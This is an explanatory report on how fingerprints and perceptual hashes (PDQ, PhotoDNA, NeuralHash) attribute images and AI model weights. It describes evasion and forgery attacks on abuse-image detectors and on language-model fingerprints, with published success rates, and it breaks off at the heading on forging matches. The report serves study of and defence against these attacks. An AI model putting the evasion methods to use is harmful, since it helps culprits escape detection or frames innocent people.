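# How far robust fingerprints can attribute AI outputs and model weights under adversarial pressure

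## What is a fingerprint, and what counts as an attribution?

Fingerprinting is a family of methods for working out where a piece of digital content or an AI model came from. A fingerprint is a signature computed from an image, a text, a model's behaviour or a model's weights, which an investigator compares with a reference on file. Attribution is the conclusion the investigator draws from that comparison. A match can support three different claims: that a file is a copy of a known one, that a particular model produced an output, or that one model was derived from another. Online platforms used fingerprints to recognise copies of known pictures and videos long before generative AI introduced the other two uses.

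The oldest kind of attribution is that one file is a copy of another. For example, a site can match a user's upload to a photograph that somebody else posted last year, even though the new file is smaller and of lower quality. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes the same technique being used to detect known illegal images and unauthorised copies of copyrighted material.

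Another kind of attribution claims that a particular output came from a particular model. Suppose a newspaper receives a picture of a flooded street and wants to know whether a particular image generator made it. There may be no original to compare it with, so the editor needs some regularity that appears in all of that generator's pictures. People often confuse this with the question of whether any AI made the picture. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) separates detection (real or fake) from source attribution (which model).

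The last claim is that one model descends from another. For example, a company might publish a chatbot model under a licence that forbids commercial use, and a few months later a competitor might start selling a suspiciously similar one. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue et al., 2025) cites a real case from 2024, in which the team behind Llama3-V released it without crediting MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, the model they had built it from, and withdrew it after public scrutiny.

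A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and builds its answer one token at a time. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine those probabilities. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from existing weights, usually to suit a narrower purpose. Developers can also merge the weights of several models, or prune a model by deleting some of its weights. Each of these methods produces a derived model, which descends from the model or models it was made from.

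In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another without copying its weights. The student may write very much like the teacher, but comparing their weights won't reveal a common ancestor unless both started from the same base.

### Why an ordinary hash will not do

A cryptographic hash is an exact tool for recognising a file. It is a function that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Its designers aim for what *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey from the US standards institute NIST, calls the "avalanche effect", in which the slightest change to the input produces a vastly different hash. Brightening one pixel of a photograph by one step out of 255 makes no visible difference, but it flips about half the bits of a common 256-bit hash, as many as substituting an entirely different photograph would.

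A hash is no better at identifying a modified model. One fine-tuning step may change each weight very slightly and leave the model's answers practically the same, but it completely changes the hash of the weights file. Storing the same weights at lower precision has the same effect, so a thief doesn't even need to train the model to change its hash.

This sensitivity makes a cryptographic hash well suited to proving that a file hasn't changed but useless for finding related files, because the hash of a slightly altered copy looks as different as the hash of an unrelated file. A perceptual hash is less exact. It is a short code, computed from the broad visual features of an image, that stays the same or nearly the same when someone alters the file without changing how the picture looks. According to NIST's survey, some pictures that look different will receive similar codes, and some that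 look alike will receive very different ones. Two different items with the same hash are a collision. Cryptographic hashes have collisions too, because there are more possible files than possible codes, but their designers try to make them infeasible to find. Any code that tolerates harmless changes has to let some different files match, and this causes most of the problems with fingerprints.

### Labels, marks and traces

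Signed metadata, one of two techniques closely related to fingerprints, is a label that travels with the file. In the best-known scheme, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) standard, the software that makes or edits an image attaches a record of its origin and signs it digitally, so that nobody can alter the record without breaking the signature. A valid signature shows who signed the record, but Young and colleagues stress that it does not show that the content is true. The label is also easy to remove or invalidate. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) lists re-encoding, resizing, a screenshot or a platform's upload process as enough to do so. C2PA therefore also allows "soft bindings", which are watermarks or fingerprints that let someone with a bare copy look up the lost record.

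A watermark is a signal that someone deliberately inserts into the content itself, in the pixels or the choice of words, for a detector to find later. It survives more handling than a label does, but someone has to insert it before release, so it can't help attribute unmarked content. *FARE* (2026), a paper on providers who certify one image generator and then quietly serve another, points out that a provider that controls the watermarking key can apply the mark to pictures from any generator. The mark is then evidence of who held the key, not of which model made the picture.

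A fingerprint requires no such preparation. The C2PA definition, which Kazempourradi and colleagues quote, begins "a set of inherent properties computable from digital content", and an archive can compute those properties for pictures taken decades ago. However, someone has to maintain a database of references and search it for every query.

European rules rely mainly on labels and watermarks. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their outputs in machine-readable form. That duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which the European Commission accepts as a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance, generally calls for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. For free-form text it calls for only the watermark,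 because plain text has nowhere to store metadata. Fingerprinting, or keeping a log of outputs, is optional and needs a registry database, according to a summary of the code by IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body.

The term "fingerprint" has no consistent meaning in this field. A passive fingerprint is a trace that a generator leaves in its outputs without anyone adding it. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* compares it to the sensor noise that forensic examiners use to link a photograph to a camera. But *DNA* (2026), another paper on tracing generated images, uses "model fingerprinting" for signatures that developers deliberately insert. In language-model research, according to Xu and colleagues, the term once covered only methods that leave the model unchanged, but researchers now increasingly apply it to hidden behaviours that owners train into their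 models. C2PA's list of soft-binding methods also counts a plain cryptographic hash among its nine fingerprints.

An intrinsic model fingerprint is a distinguishing property that a model has without any change to its weights. An inserted model fingerprint is a secret behaviour that an owner trains or edits into the model to recognise it later, such as a fixed and improbable reply to a secret question.

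### How close is close enough?

Fingerprints of related items are often not identical, so matching requires a threshold, which is the largest distance between two signatures that still counts as a match. For short codes, the distance is usually the number of bits in which they differ. If the threshold is 30 bits, a pair that differs in 12 matches and a pair that differs in 90 does not. Two different items whose hashes fall within the threshold form a near-collision, which in practice causes the same false alarm as an exact collision.

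A test's false positive rate is the share of non-matching items that it wrongly matches, and its false negative rate is the share of true matches that it misses. Loosening the threshold for a match lowers the false negative rate but raises the false positive rate. No threshold is right for every use. According to NIST, a detector that finds 80% of true cases at a false positive rate of 1% may or may not be good enough, depending on how it is used and what follows from a mistake.

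An investigator most needs to know how likely a given match is to be right. Calculating this requires both rates and the base rate, which is how common true matches are among the items tested. Suppose a platform tests 1,000,000 images, of which 1,000 came from model A. The test catches 95% of model A's images and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

- True matches: 0.95 × 1,000 = 950
- False matches: 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990
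- Share of matches that are right: 950 / (950 + 9,990) ≈ 9%

Although the test sounds excellent, more than nine in ten of the images it flagged came from somewhere else. In general, if a fraction *p* of the items truly match, and the test catches a share *t* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, then the share of flagged items that truly match is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, this share depends mostly on *f*. For even half of the flagged images in this example to be true matches, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%.

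The same test can also provide very good evidence when other evidence has already narrowed the field. If 500 of 1,000 images came from model A, the test returns 475 true matches and 5 false ones, so 99% of its matches are right. A quoted accuracy therefore means little unless we also know roughly what share of the tested items came from the model.

False matches are also a problem in copy detection, because the system compares each query with every entry in the registry. Kazempourradi and colleagues say that a service with millions of items needs a rate of at most one false match per ten million comparisons. Even at that rate, searching a million entries would produce 0.1 false matches on average, so if the errors were independent, roughly one unregistered picture in ten would match something. Each false match attaches an unrelated item's history to the picture, which is one reason Young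 and colleagues recommend that a person review potential matches.

### Which sources are in the running?

Error rates also depend on which sources are candidates. Closed-world attribution means choosing among known candidate sources. *Attribution as Retrieval* (2026) describes the image version as a classification task that assumes all the generators are known during training. Such a system will still attribute an image from a newly released generator to one of its candidates, because those are its only possible outputs.

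Open-world attribution means identifying a source when the true one may be unknown to the system. The system must be able to answer "none of these" or, in some designs, group pictures from new sources without naming them. This is harder than choosing from a complete list of sources, but nearly every newsroom or court faces it. *FARE* finds that earlier source-attribution studies nonetheless typically assume a closed world. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, similarly object that classifiers that tell language models apart by their style work only on a fixed list of models, while new models keep appearing.

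### When someone wants the wrong answer

The errors described so far are accidental, but an adversary can also cause errors deliberately. Removal, also called evasion, means changing content or a model so that the test misses a true match (a false negative). Forgery means making content or a model match a source it did not come from (a false positive).

*Smudged Fingerprints* (Yao and Juarez, 2025) defines removal and forgery formally for images. Let *F* be a system that extracts the fingerprint from an image *x* and attributes the image to one of a fixed set of generators, and let *y* be the true source. The attacker looks for an altered image *x′* within a small distance ε of *x*, so that the picture still looks good. Removal succeeds if *F*(*x′*) ≠ *y*, so any wrong generator will do. Forgery succeeds if *F*(*x′*) = *t*, where *t* is a particular wrong generator that the attacker picked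 beforehand.

Removal and forgery also harm different people. Removal lets a culprit escape, such as the person who used a banned generator to fake the flood picture or the company selling a stolen model. Forgery implicates an innocent party. A developer is blamed for a picture its generator never produced, or a user's harmless photograph matches an entry in a database of illegal images. Forgery can also take the form of a false claim, in which someone asserts ownership of a model that another developer made independently. A filter that only slows the spread of known images can tolerate some removal, but evidence that will make someone lose their reputation or a lawsuit must above all withstand forgery.

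In a closed world, the two harms can occur together. Yao and Juarez note that when an attacker removes the true trace, the system typically picks a different model from its list, with low confidence. An attacker who only wanted to avoid being identified may therefore cause an innocent party to be blamed.

Error rates measured on ordinary files are a poor guide to how a fingerprint performs against an adversary. A rate of one false match in ten million covers only matches that happen by chance, and a forger does not rely on chance. Nasery and colleagues make the same distinction for language models between benign robustness, which covers routine fine-tuning and everyday variations in use, and adversarial robustness, which covers attempts by whoever runs the model to defeat the check.

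An attacker's options depend on how much of the system they can see. White-box access includes the internals of a model or detector, while black-box access is limited to its inputs and outputs. NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system and a black-box attacker as one with little or no knowledge and perhaps only the ability to send queries, with "gray-box" cases in between. Assuming white-box access is a strong assumption, but it tests a system against the worst case. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the scheme it targets. Testing against adaptive attacks matters because, as NIST observes, researchers have repeatedly published defences after testing them against weak attackers, and stronger attackers have then broken them.

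Any claim about access should specify who has it and to what. An attacker may know everything about an image generator but nothing about the detector that examines its pictures. With stolen language models, the suspect usually has more access than the owner. In the setting that Nasery and colleagues study, the host of a copied model has the weights, can alter them, and knows everything about the fingerprinting method except the owner's secret random choices. The owner has to prove the copying but can only send queries and read the replies.

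## How do perceptual hashes recognise altered copies?

A perceptual hash tolerates harmless changes because it leaves out most of the information in the image. Designers try to keep features that survive ordinary copying, such as the broad pattern of light and dark, and discard those that don't, such as fine detail and exact colour.

A perceptual hash encodes how a picture looks rather than which objects are in it. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology*, by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, explains that very similar pictures of two different objects could match, while very different pictures of the same object would not. For example, a perceptual hash should treat photographs of the same bridge taken from opposite banks as unrelated.

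### From picture to code

*Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) describes the sequence that most perceptual hashes follow. The software first normalises the image, usually by resizing it to fixed dimensions and often by converting it to greyscale. It then computes features, which are numbers that describe the image's visual structure, and turns them into a code. Finally, it measures the distance between that code and the codes on file. Engineers chose the features by hand in older designs, while newer ones, called deep perceptual hashes, use a neural network that learns them from examples.

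Binary hashes are usually compared by counting the bits that differ, a number known as the Hamming distance. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar et al., 2024) cites earlier measurements in which many normal edits changed less than 10% of the bits in an image's hash, while most pairs of distinct images differed in more than 30%. A sensible matching threshold lies between these figures.

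### PDQ

Facebook (now Meta) published PDQ in 2019 for finding copies of harmful photographs. In Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), the company credited much of the inspiration to pHash, an older open-source hash. PDQ's specification is public, so anyone can follow the calculation:

1. The software shrinks the picture if necessary and converts its colours to brightness values.
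2. A filter averages neighbouring pixels and reduces the picture to a grid of 64 × 64 values.
3. A discrete cosine transform rewrites the grid as a mixture of wave patterns, some broad and some fine. Each pattern gets a coefficient, a number that measures how strongly it is present. The software keeps a 16 × 16 block of coefficients for broad patterns, which makes 256 numbers.
4. The software finds the median of those numbers and writes a 1 for each coefficient above it and a 0 for each of the others.

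PDQ produces a 256-bit hash and a quality score, which is based on how sharply brightness varies across the 64 × 64 grid. A low score means the image has too few features for its hash to be informative, as with a photograph of a blank wall.

These steps explain which edits PDQ can tolerate. Saving a picture as a lower-quality JPEG mainly disturbs fine detail, which PDQ discards. As long as no pixels reach pure black or white, raising the contrast multiplies every coefficient and the median by the same factor, so each coefficient stays on the same side of the median and no bit changes.

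Using the median also means that half the bits in a normal PDQ hash are 1s and half are 0s. If a small edit pushes one coefficient above the median, another must drop below it, so bits flip in pairs and the distance between two such hashes is always even. The documentation for a version of PDQ on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software written in the Go language, quotes Facebook's recommended threshold as a distance of 31 or less, while Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, report it as 30 or less. For images of reasonable quality, the two rules accept the same pairs because the distance is never 31.

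Dalins and his co-authors, from the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, tested PDQ on 225,887 images from police investigations. They altered each image and measured how many bits of its hash changed. Converting the file to another format left 94.85% of hashes unchanged, and 99.96% stayed within the threshold for a match. Nearly all thumbnails 256 pixels long still matched their originals, and adding a short piece of text usually changed fewer than 20 bits. But adding a large opaque logo in one corner pushed slightly more than half of the copies outside the threshold.

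Cropping and rotation disrupted matching the most. Removing less than 5% of a picture pushed its hash past the threshold, and after a crop of about 20% the distances were close to those between unrelated images. Rotation had a similar effect beyond about 5 degrees. Each coefficient depends on the entire frame, so trimming the edges shifts the picture relative to every wave pattern.

PDQ can help recognise mirrored and quarter-turned copies. A program can derive their hashes from the same transform by flipping signs or swapping rows and columns, according to docs.rs' *pdqhash 0.1.1*, the documentation for another version of the software. But when Dalins and colleagues compared cropped images with these extra hashes, the closest hash still differed by about 57 bits on average. Catching such copies would require a threshold near 60, which they expected to produce many more false positives.

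### PhotoDNA

PhotoDNA is older than PDQ and much less open. Microsoft developed it with Hany Farid of Dartmouth College in 2009 to find known images of child sexual abuse. It produces a 1,152-bit hash. Microsoft has never published the exact algorithm, and companies must sign a non-disclosure agreement to use it.

Researchers can compute PhotoDNA hashes without knowing for certain how the program produces them, because somebody extracted a working copy from forensic software in 2020. *Squint Hard Enough* (Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, 2023) summarises an unofficial description by the researcher Neal Krawetz. In that account, the program shrinks the image to 26 × 26 pixels, converts it to greyscale and divides it into a 6 × 6 grid of overlapping regions. For each region, it adds up how strongly brightness changes in each of four directions. The 36 regions yield 144 numbers, which would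 fill 1,152 bits at eight bits each. The regions overlap so that trimming an edge does not change the hash too much.

Microsoft has not confirmed this description. It also hasn't disclosed the distance measure and threshold its service uses, so published error rates for PhotoDNA depend on settings that researchers chose.

Keeping PhotoDNA's algorithm secret is practical because it normally runs on a company's own servers. Educated Guesswork's *Perceptual versus cryptographic hashes for CSAM scanning*, a blog post on abuse-image detection, argues that this secrecy matters for security, since evasion and forgery both become much easier once an attacker has the algorithm. Apple's design lost this protection because its hash had to run on customers' devices.

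### NeuralHash

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan, which it later withdrew, to check photographs for known abuse images as users uploaded them to iCloud. Each phone would have hashed the photographs with NeuralHash. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) explains that slightly cropping a photograph, resizing it or converting it to black and white should not change its hash.

The company published only an outline of the method. Most of the details come from *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021), for which Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues extracted the network from a Mac. The software resizes a picture to 360 × 360 pixels and passes it through a neural network with 1.8 million parameters. The network outputs a list of 128 numbers, which we can think of as the coordinates of a point in 128-dimensional space.

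Apple trained the network by contrastive learning, which pairs each training image with either an altered version of itself or a different image. Training adjusts the network until it places altered versions close to their originals and different images further away. Apple did not disclose the training images or the exact settings, but it stated in a separate security review that it had not trained NeuralHash on abuse images (Apple, 2021). The network judges whether two files show the same picture, so it cannot recognise abuse in a photograph that nobody has catalogued.

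The software turns the point into bits using 96 fixed hyperplanes. A hyperplane divides a many-dimensional space into two sides, as a straight line divides a sheet of paper. For each hyperplane, the software writes a 1 if the point lies on one side and a 0 if it lies on the other, which gives a 96-bit hash. Points that are close together are rarely on opposite sides of a hyperplane. If the hyperplanes pass through the origin in random directions, two points whose directions from the origin differ by 9 degrees will disagree on about 5% of the bits, or roughly 5 out of 96, and two points at right angles will disagree on about half.

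A point very close to a hyperplane can cross it after a trivial change. Educated Guesswork quotes a developer who found that even different Apple devices produce slightly different hashes for the same picture, because small rounding errors accumulate across more than 200 layers of the network. The blog interprets Apple's design as requiring exact matches, which would make these differences a problem. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel read Apple's documents as allowing near matches too.

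### Properties of a secure perceptual hash

Cryptographers judge an ordinary hash by how hard it is to find inputs that produce particular outputs. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel adapt this standard to image hashes. They write *H*(*x*) for the hash of image *x*, *d* for the distance between two hashes and τ for the matching threshold.

- **Preimage resistance:** someone who knows only a hash *H*(*x*) cannot feasibly find any image *x′* with the same hash, or one within distance τ of it. They also cannot reconstruct the original picture from the hash or learn anything meaningful about it.
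- **Second-preimage resistance:** someone who has an image *x*₁ and its hash cannot feasibly find an unmodified image *x*₂ that looks different but has the same hash. This requirement, too, extends to hashes within the threshold.
- **Illegitimate collision resistance:** nobody can feasibly find any two images that look different and have *H*(*x*₁) = *H*(*x*₂) or *d*(*H*(*x*₁), *H*(*x*₂)) ≤ τ. This covers both untouched photographs that happen to match and images that someone has altered to make them match.
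- **Accuracy:** images that look the same, or very similar, receive the same or similar hashes.

The phrase "look different" is essential, because it is easy to find two files with the same perceptual hash. Re-saving a photograph usually produces a second file with the same hash, which is how the system is supposed to work.

A hash that lacks accuracy misses altered copies. If it lacks preimage resistance, someone who obtains one hash from a database of banned images can make a harmless picture that matches it, without seeing the banned image. Collision resistance is the hardest of the three security properties to achieve, because someone looking for a collision can choose both images. Among *N* images there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of possible matches grows roughly with the square of the number of images. For an ideal 96-bit hash, the first collision should appear after about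 2⁴⁸ images, or 280 trillion, even though there are 2⁹⁶ possible codes.

### The price of tolerance

We can calculate how accuracy conflicts with the other properties. Suppose that every bit of an unrelated image's hash is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the bits are independent of one another. All 2ⁿ codes of length *n* are then equally likely. The number of codes that differ from a given reference in exactly *i* places is C(*n*, *i*), the number of ways to choose *i* positions out of *n*. The chance that an unrelated image falls within distance *t* of the reference is therefore:

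P(*n*, *t*) = [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *t*)] / 2ⁿ

A 16-bit code is too short for real use, but it keeps the numbers manageable. Of the 65,536 possible codes, 137 match at a threshold of 2: the reference itself, the 16 codes that differ from it in one bit and the 120 that differ in two.

| Threshold *t* | Codes that match | Chance of an accidental match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 65,536 |
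| 2 | 137 | about 0.2% (1 in 478) |
| 4 | 2,517 | about 3.8% (1 in 26) |

Allowing up to four wrong bits instead of none raises the number of acceptable codes from one to 2,517. This makes an accidental match about 2,500 times as likely and gives a forger more codes to aim for. Educated Guesswork similarly notes that perceptual hashes make evasion harder than cryptographic hashes do, but forgery easier.

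Longer codes make accidental matches much rarer. If we tolerate errors in up to one-eighth of the bits, the chance of an accidental match is 1 in 478 for 16 bits, about 1 in 104,000 for 32 bits and about 1 in 3.6 billion for 64 bits. By the same formula, PDQ's 256 bits and threshold of 31 give a chance of roughly 1 in 10³⁷. Even the looser threshold of 60 that cropped pictures would require gives about 1 in 4 × 10¹⁷. If those figures held in practice, a platform could compare every photograph ever taken with a large database and hardly ever see an accidental match.

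### Why real images match more often

The formula assumes fair, independent bits, but real photographs don't produce them. Many pictures have a bright sky at the top or a face in the middle, so some bits usually have the same value.

Bias alone can make accidental matches much more common. If a bit equals 1 with probability *p*, two unrelated images agree on it with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². That is 50% for a fair bit, but 68% for a bit that equals 1 in 80% of images. If all 16 bits of a code had that bias, two unrelated images would have identical codes about 0.2% of the time, as often as they would match with fair bits and a threshold of 2. At that threshold, the biased codes would match 7.3% of the time.

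Correlation between bits also makes false matches more likely, even when each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Suppose the 16 bits form eight pairs, and the two bits in each pair are always equal. The code then carries only eight bits of information, so two unrelated images have identical codes once in 256 comparisons instead of once in 65,536. A threshold of 2 accepts 3.5% of comparisons between unrelated images.

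Deployed hashes have both biased and correlated bits. Dalins and colleagues found that some PDQ bits were clearly biased, particularly within the collection of abuse images, and that the bias was weaker when they combined several collections. They suspect that images of the same genre tend to share compositions, as passport photographs do. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested NeuralHash on several types of image, using 30,000 of each. For pictures without people, every bit equalled 1 between 35% and 65% of the time, close to the 50% expected of an unbiased bit. For photographs of faces, 30 of the 96 bits fell outside that range. About 14% of bit pairs agreed noticeably more or less often than chance for faces, compared with 0.2% for pictures without people.

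To measure the combined effect, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel calculated how long an ideal hash would have to be to produce as many matches between different-looking faces as they observed. NeuralHash's 96-bit hashes were equivalent to an ideal hash of about 31 bits. PhotoDNA's 1,152-bit hashes were equivalent to one of between 29 and 34 bits, depending on which of two proposed thresholds they used. The PhotoDNA figure includes the effect of tolerance because they counted near matches. The NeuralHash figure counts only exact matches, so allowing near matches would lower it further.

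Most of NeuralHash's loss of effective length seems to come from correlation between its bits. The calculation for bias alone implies an effective length of about 87 bits for faces, so correlation must account for most of the remaining fall to 31. An ideal 31-bit code would match by accident about once in two billion comparisons, so roughly one in 2,000 searches through a million faces would produce a false match.

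These effective lengths apply only to pictures of faces. The faces came from a collection of mostly frontal celebrity portraits, which resemble one another more than a typical user's photographs do. The researchers found no false matches among their pictures without people. But people take a lot of portraits, and an average error rate over all kinds of images can hide a much higher rate for portraits.

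A platform can reduce the harm from accidental matches by waiting for several before it acts. Apple planned to review an account only after about 30 of its photographs had matched. It assumed that at most one photograph in a million would match by accident, and chose that threshold to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. This calculation again assumes that accidental matches are independent. If a parent takes 40 nearly identical pictures of a child and one matches by accident, several others may match too.

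### Accidents and forgeries

Adding bits to a hash reduces accidental matches as long as the new bits carry new information, but a longer hash also reveals more about the original picture. Madden and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct images from their hashes and had some success with faces and handwritten digits, but only from PhotoDNA's 1,152-bit hashes. Even then, nobody could have recognised the person from the reconstructed face.

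The code's length offers much less protection against a deliberate forger. The formula gives the odds for someone who tries unrelated pictures at random. A forger can do little better than that against a cryptographic hash, because a failed attempt gives no clue about what to try next. But to be accurate, a perceptual hash must change only slightly when the picture changes slightly, so a forger who can compute the hash can see whether an alteration has brought it closer to the target. The difficulty of forgery therefore depends much more on how the hash responds to small changes than on the number of possible codes.

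Prokos and colleagues also attribute the weakness of these hashes under attack to their most useful feature, their tolerance of small modifications. PDQ's designers claimed good performance only for images that nobody had altered to defeat it. But when Prokos and colleagues tried to forge matches for both hashes, the 256-bit PDQ was somewhat more resistant than the 1,152-bit PhotoDNA.

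## How have perceptual hashes been evaded and made to collide?

Soon after Apple announced its scanning plan in August 2021, a developer extracted the NeuralHash network from Apple's software and posted a tool for running it on other machines, which gave potential attackers white-box access to the hash. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2021) reports that Apple called the network's accessibility "expected behavior".

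Collisions appeared almost at once. Struppek and colleagues cite three public demonstrations of software that alters a picture until it has the same NeuralHash as an unrelated one. A single pair of colliding pictures does not refute Apple's one-in-a-trillion claim, which was about the chance of wrongly flagging an account in a given year. Apple also had a threshold of about 30 matches, its engineers had mentioned possible further verification, and people would review the matching pictures before Apple reported anyone.

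The 30-match threshold protects well against accidental matches but poorly against forged ones, since someone who can forge one match can forge 30 and send them all to the same victim. A further automated check helps against forgery if it uses a different algorithm that the forger cannot run. A human reviewer would see that the forged pictures were harmless, but would have to look at somebody's private photographs to do so, and a large enough batch of forgeries could keep reviewers busy for a long time.

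Apple cancelled the plan in December 2022, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that NeuralHash is still on all Apple devices, for a purpose Apple has not disclosed. They also report that Apple replaced the Mac version around the end of 2023 without explanation.

### Collisions that nobody made

The 2021 demonstrations used altered pictures. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel instead looked for natural collisions, in which two unaltered pictures that look different happen to have the same hash. They hashed six sets of 202,599 images each. One set contained no people, and the other five contained the same celebrity portraits, either unaltered or with some kind of blur. They included the blurred versions because abuse images often have blurred faces. They compared the images within each set and looked at the pairs with identical NeuralHashes. If they could not decide whether two pictures looked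 alike, they did not count the pair as a collision.

| Image set | False collisions | Hashes computed before the first | Similar images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No people | 0 | none found | not measured |
| Faces, no blur | 12 | 2^16.1 (about 70,000) | 64.7% |
| Faces, light blur | 12 | 2^15.2 (about 38,000) | 65.9% |
| Only the face blurred | 6 | 2^16.1 (about 70,000) | 77.3% |
| Faces, medium blur | 126 | 2^12.6 (about 6,200) | 57.9% |
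| Faces, heavy blur | 270 | 2^11.6 (about 3,100) | 47.3% |

An ideal 96-bit hash would produce its first collision after about 2^48 images, roughly four billion times as many as NeuralHash needed for unblurred faces. The newer Mac version produced 12 collisions among unblurred faces, the same number as the old version. With light blur, it produced 50, compared with 12 for the old version.

Twelve collisions among 200,000 pictures may sound like a lot, but the researchers made far more than 200,000 comparisons. The number of pairs in the set is:

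202,599 × 202,598 / 2 ≈ 20.5 billion

The 12 false collisions among 20.5 billion pairs of face images amount to one per 1.7 billion pairs. This rate is very low by everyday standards but far too high for a 96-bit hash, because the chance of even one collision among that many pairs should have been about one in four quintillion (4 × 10^18).

Whether one in 1.7 billion is good enough depends on how many comparisons a service makes. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that in a collection of one million unblurred faces, 0.06% of the pictures would share a hash with a different-looking picture. The estimate rises to 0.55% for ten million faces and 5.46% for 100 million. For 100 million heavily blurred faces, it is 77.5%.

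These percentages rise as the collection grows because the calculation compares every picture with every other. A scanning service compares each upload only with its list of banned images. With a million such faces on the list, about one uploaded portrait in 1,700 would match by accident, almost 600 times the highest rate Apple had assumed.

At this error rate, a customer with 10,000 portraits would expect about six false matches. If the matches were independent, the chance of reaching the threshold of 30 and being wrongly flagged would be roughly one in a trillion, so Apple's one-in-a-trillion claim would more or less hold. But a customer with 20,000 portraits would expect about 12 false matches, and the chance of a wrongful flag would be about 1 in 180,000, which is millions of times higher. The threshold is a strong safeguard, but the same guarantee can't cover all accounts unless the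 error rate per photograph is very low.

NeuralHash also missed most of the matches it should have found. The face collection included at least 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates that should have shared a hash with another picture, but the paper reports that 64.7% of them did not. (Its counts, 1,559 matches out of 4,629, give about 66%.) The test counted only identical hashes as matches, so a system that also accepted similar hashes would miss fewer copies.

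### PhotoDNA and the "one in 50 billion" claim

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran the same test on PhotoDNA with the unblurred faces. They took two thresholds, 150 and 175, from earlier research that measured the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between hashes.

| Threshold | False collisions | Hashes computed before the first | Similar images missed | Estimated false matches among 100 million faces |
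|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 | 2^17 (about 131,000) | 24.1% | 0.51% |
| 175 | 32 | 2^14.6 (about 25,000) | 17.8% | 16.1% |

The earlier research found no false matches below a distance of 200 and suggested that thresholds in this range would miss fewer than 1% of true copies. The new results contradict both findings, but the large-scale estimate for the stricter threshold is based on a single collision, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

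A 2023 European Commission report gives PhotoDNA's false positive rate as no more than 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced that number to congressional testimony by PhotoDNA's co-creator Hany Farid, but found no explanation there of how he arrived at it. They concluded that the real rate is many orders of magnitude higher.

That conclusion depends on whether the 50 billion refers to comparisons or images. At a threshold of 150, PhotoDNA produced one false match in 20.5 billion comparisons between faces. If the official figure refers to comparisons, this result is compatible with it, since one false match is too few to tell the two rates apart. At 175, the rate was about one in 640 million, which is clearly worse than claimed. But Microsoft's original requirement, drawn up with Farid and the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, concerned the chance of misclassifying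 an image, and each image is compared with every entry on the list. On that reading, the researchers are right that PhotoDNA falls far short for faces.

Neither company disputed the measurements. Apple told the researchers it had reproduced all of their results and was investigating solutions. Microsoft began discussing the shortcomings with them. The researchers say their PhotoDNA results hold for the version now in use.

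It is less clear how well the results apply to real scanning. More than 70% of the celebrity portraits show white people. Real abuse images are probably more varied, which should make accidental matches rarer. The researchers asked organisations that hold such images to help with a test, but none had agreed when they submitted the paper. So we don't have an independent estimate of the error rate on real abuse images.

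### Evading a match

Evading a match is easier than forging one because any hash far enough from the original will work, and published success rates for evasion are correspondingly high.

Struppek and colleagues attacked NeuralHash with full access to the network and changed the hash of every one of 10,000 ordinary photographs. In a more restricted version of the attack, they altered an average of only 21.5 pixels per picture and still succeeded 98% of the time. These results slightly overstate the attack's strength, because the researchers counted a single changed bit as a success, which would not defeat a system that accepts near matches. But the main attack still succeeded every time when they required half of the bits to change. The pictures altered in that test scored about 0.96 on a standard measure of visual similarity, where 1 means identical.

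An evader may not need any access to the hash function. The same researchers applied common edits to nearly 1.3 million photographs. Moderate compression changed only about 2% of NeuralHash's bits on average, but some other edits changed more than 30%.

Jain and colleagues used only black-box access to attack five older hashes, including PDQ and versions of pHash. They evaded detection with more than 99.9% of images while keeping the content recognisable. Their attacker knows the matching threshold and can make as many queries as necessary, which is realistic when the hash runs on the attacker's own phone.

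They also considered two remedies. The first is to loosen the threshold so that altered copies still match, but they estimate that a threshold loose enough to make the attack harder would probably flag more than a billion images a day on a large messaging service. The second is to add altered copies to the database as they are found. This wouldn't help much, because the attack produces a different alteration each time, and the hashes of the altered copies are far apart.

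Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Atkscopes*, evaded pHash, PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash with all 50 images they tried. They had full access to NeuralHash and treated the other three as black boxes. For PDQ, they required the altered image's hash to differ from the original's by more than 92 of 256 bits, about three times Facebook's recommended threshold. This is strong evidence because a looser threshold makes evasion harder. Evading PDQ required larger visible changes than evading the other hashes.

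### Forging a match

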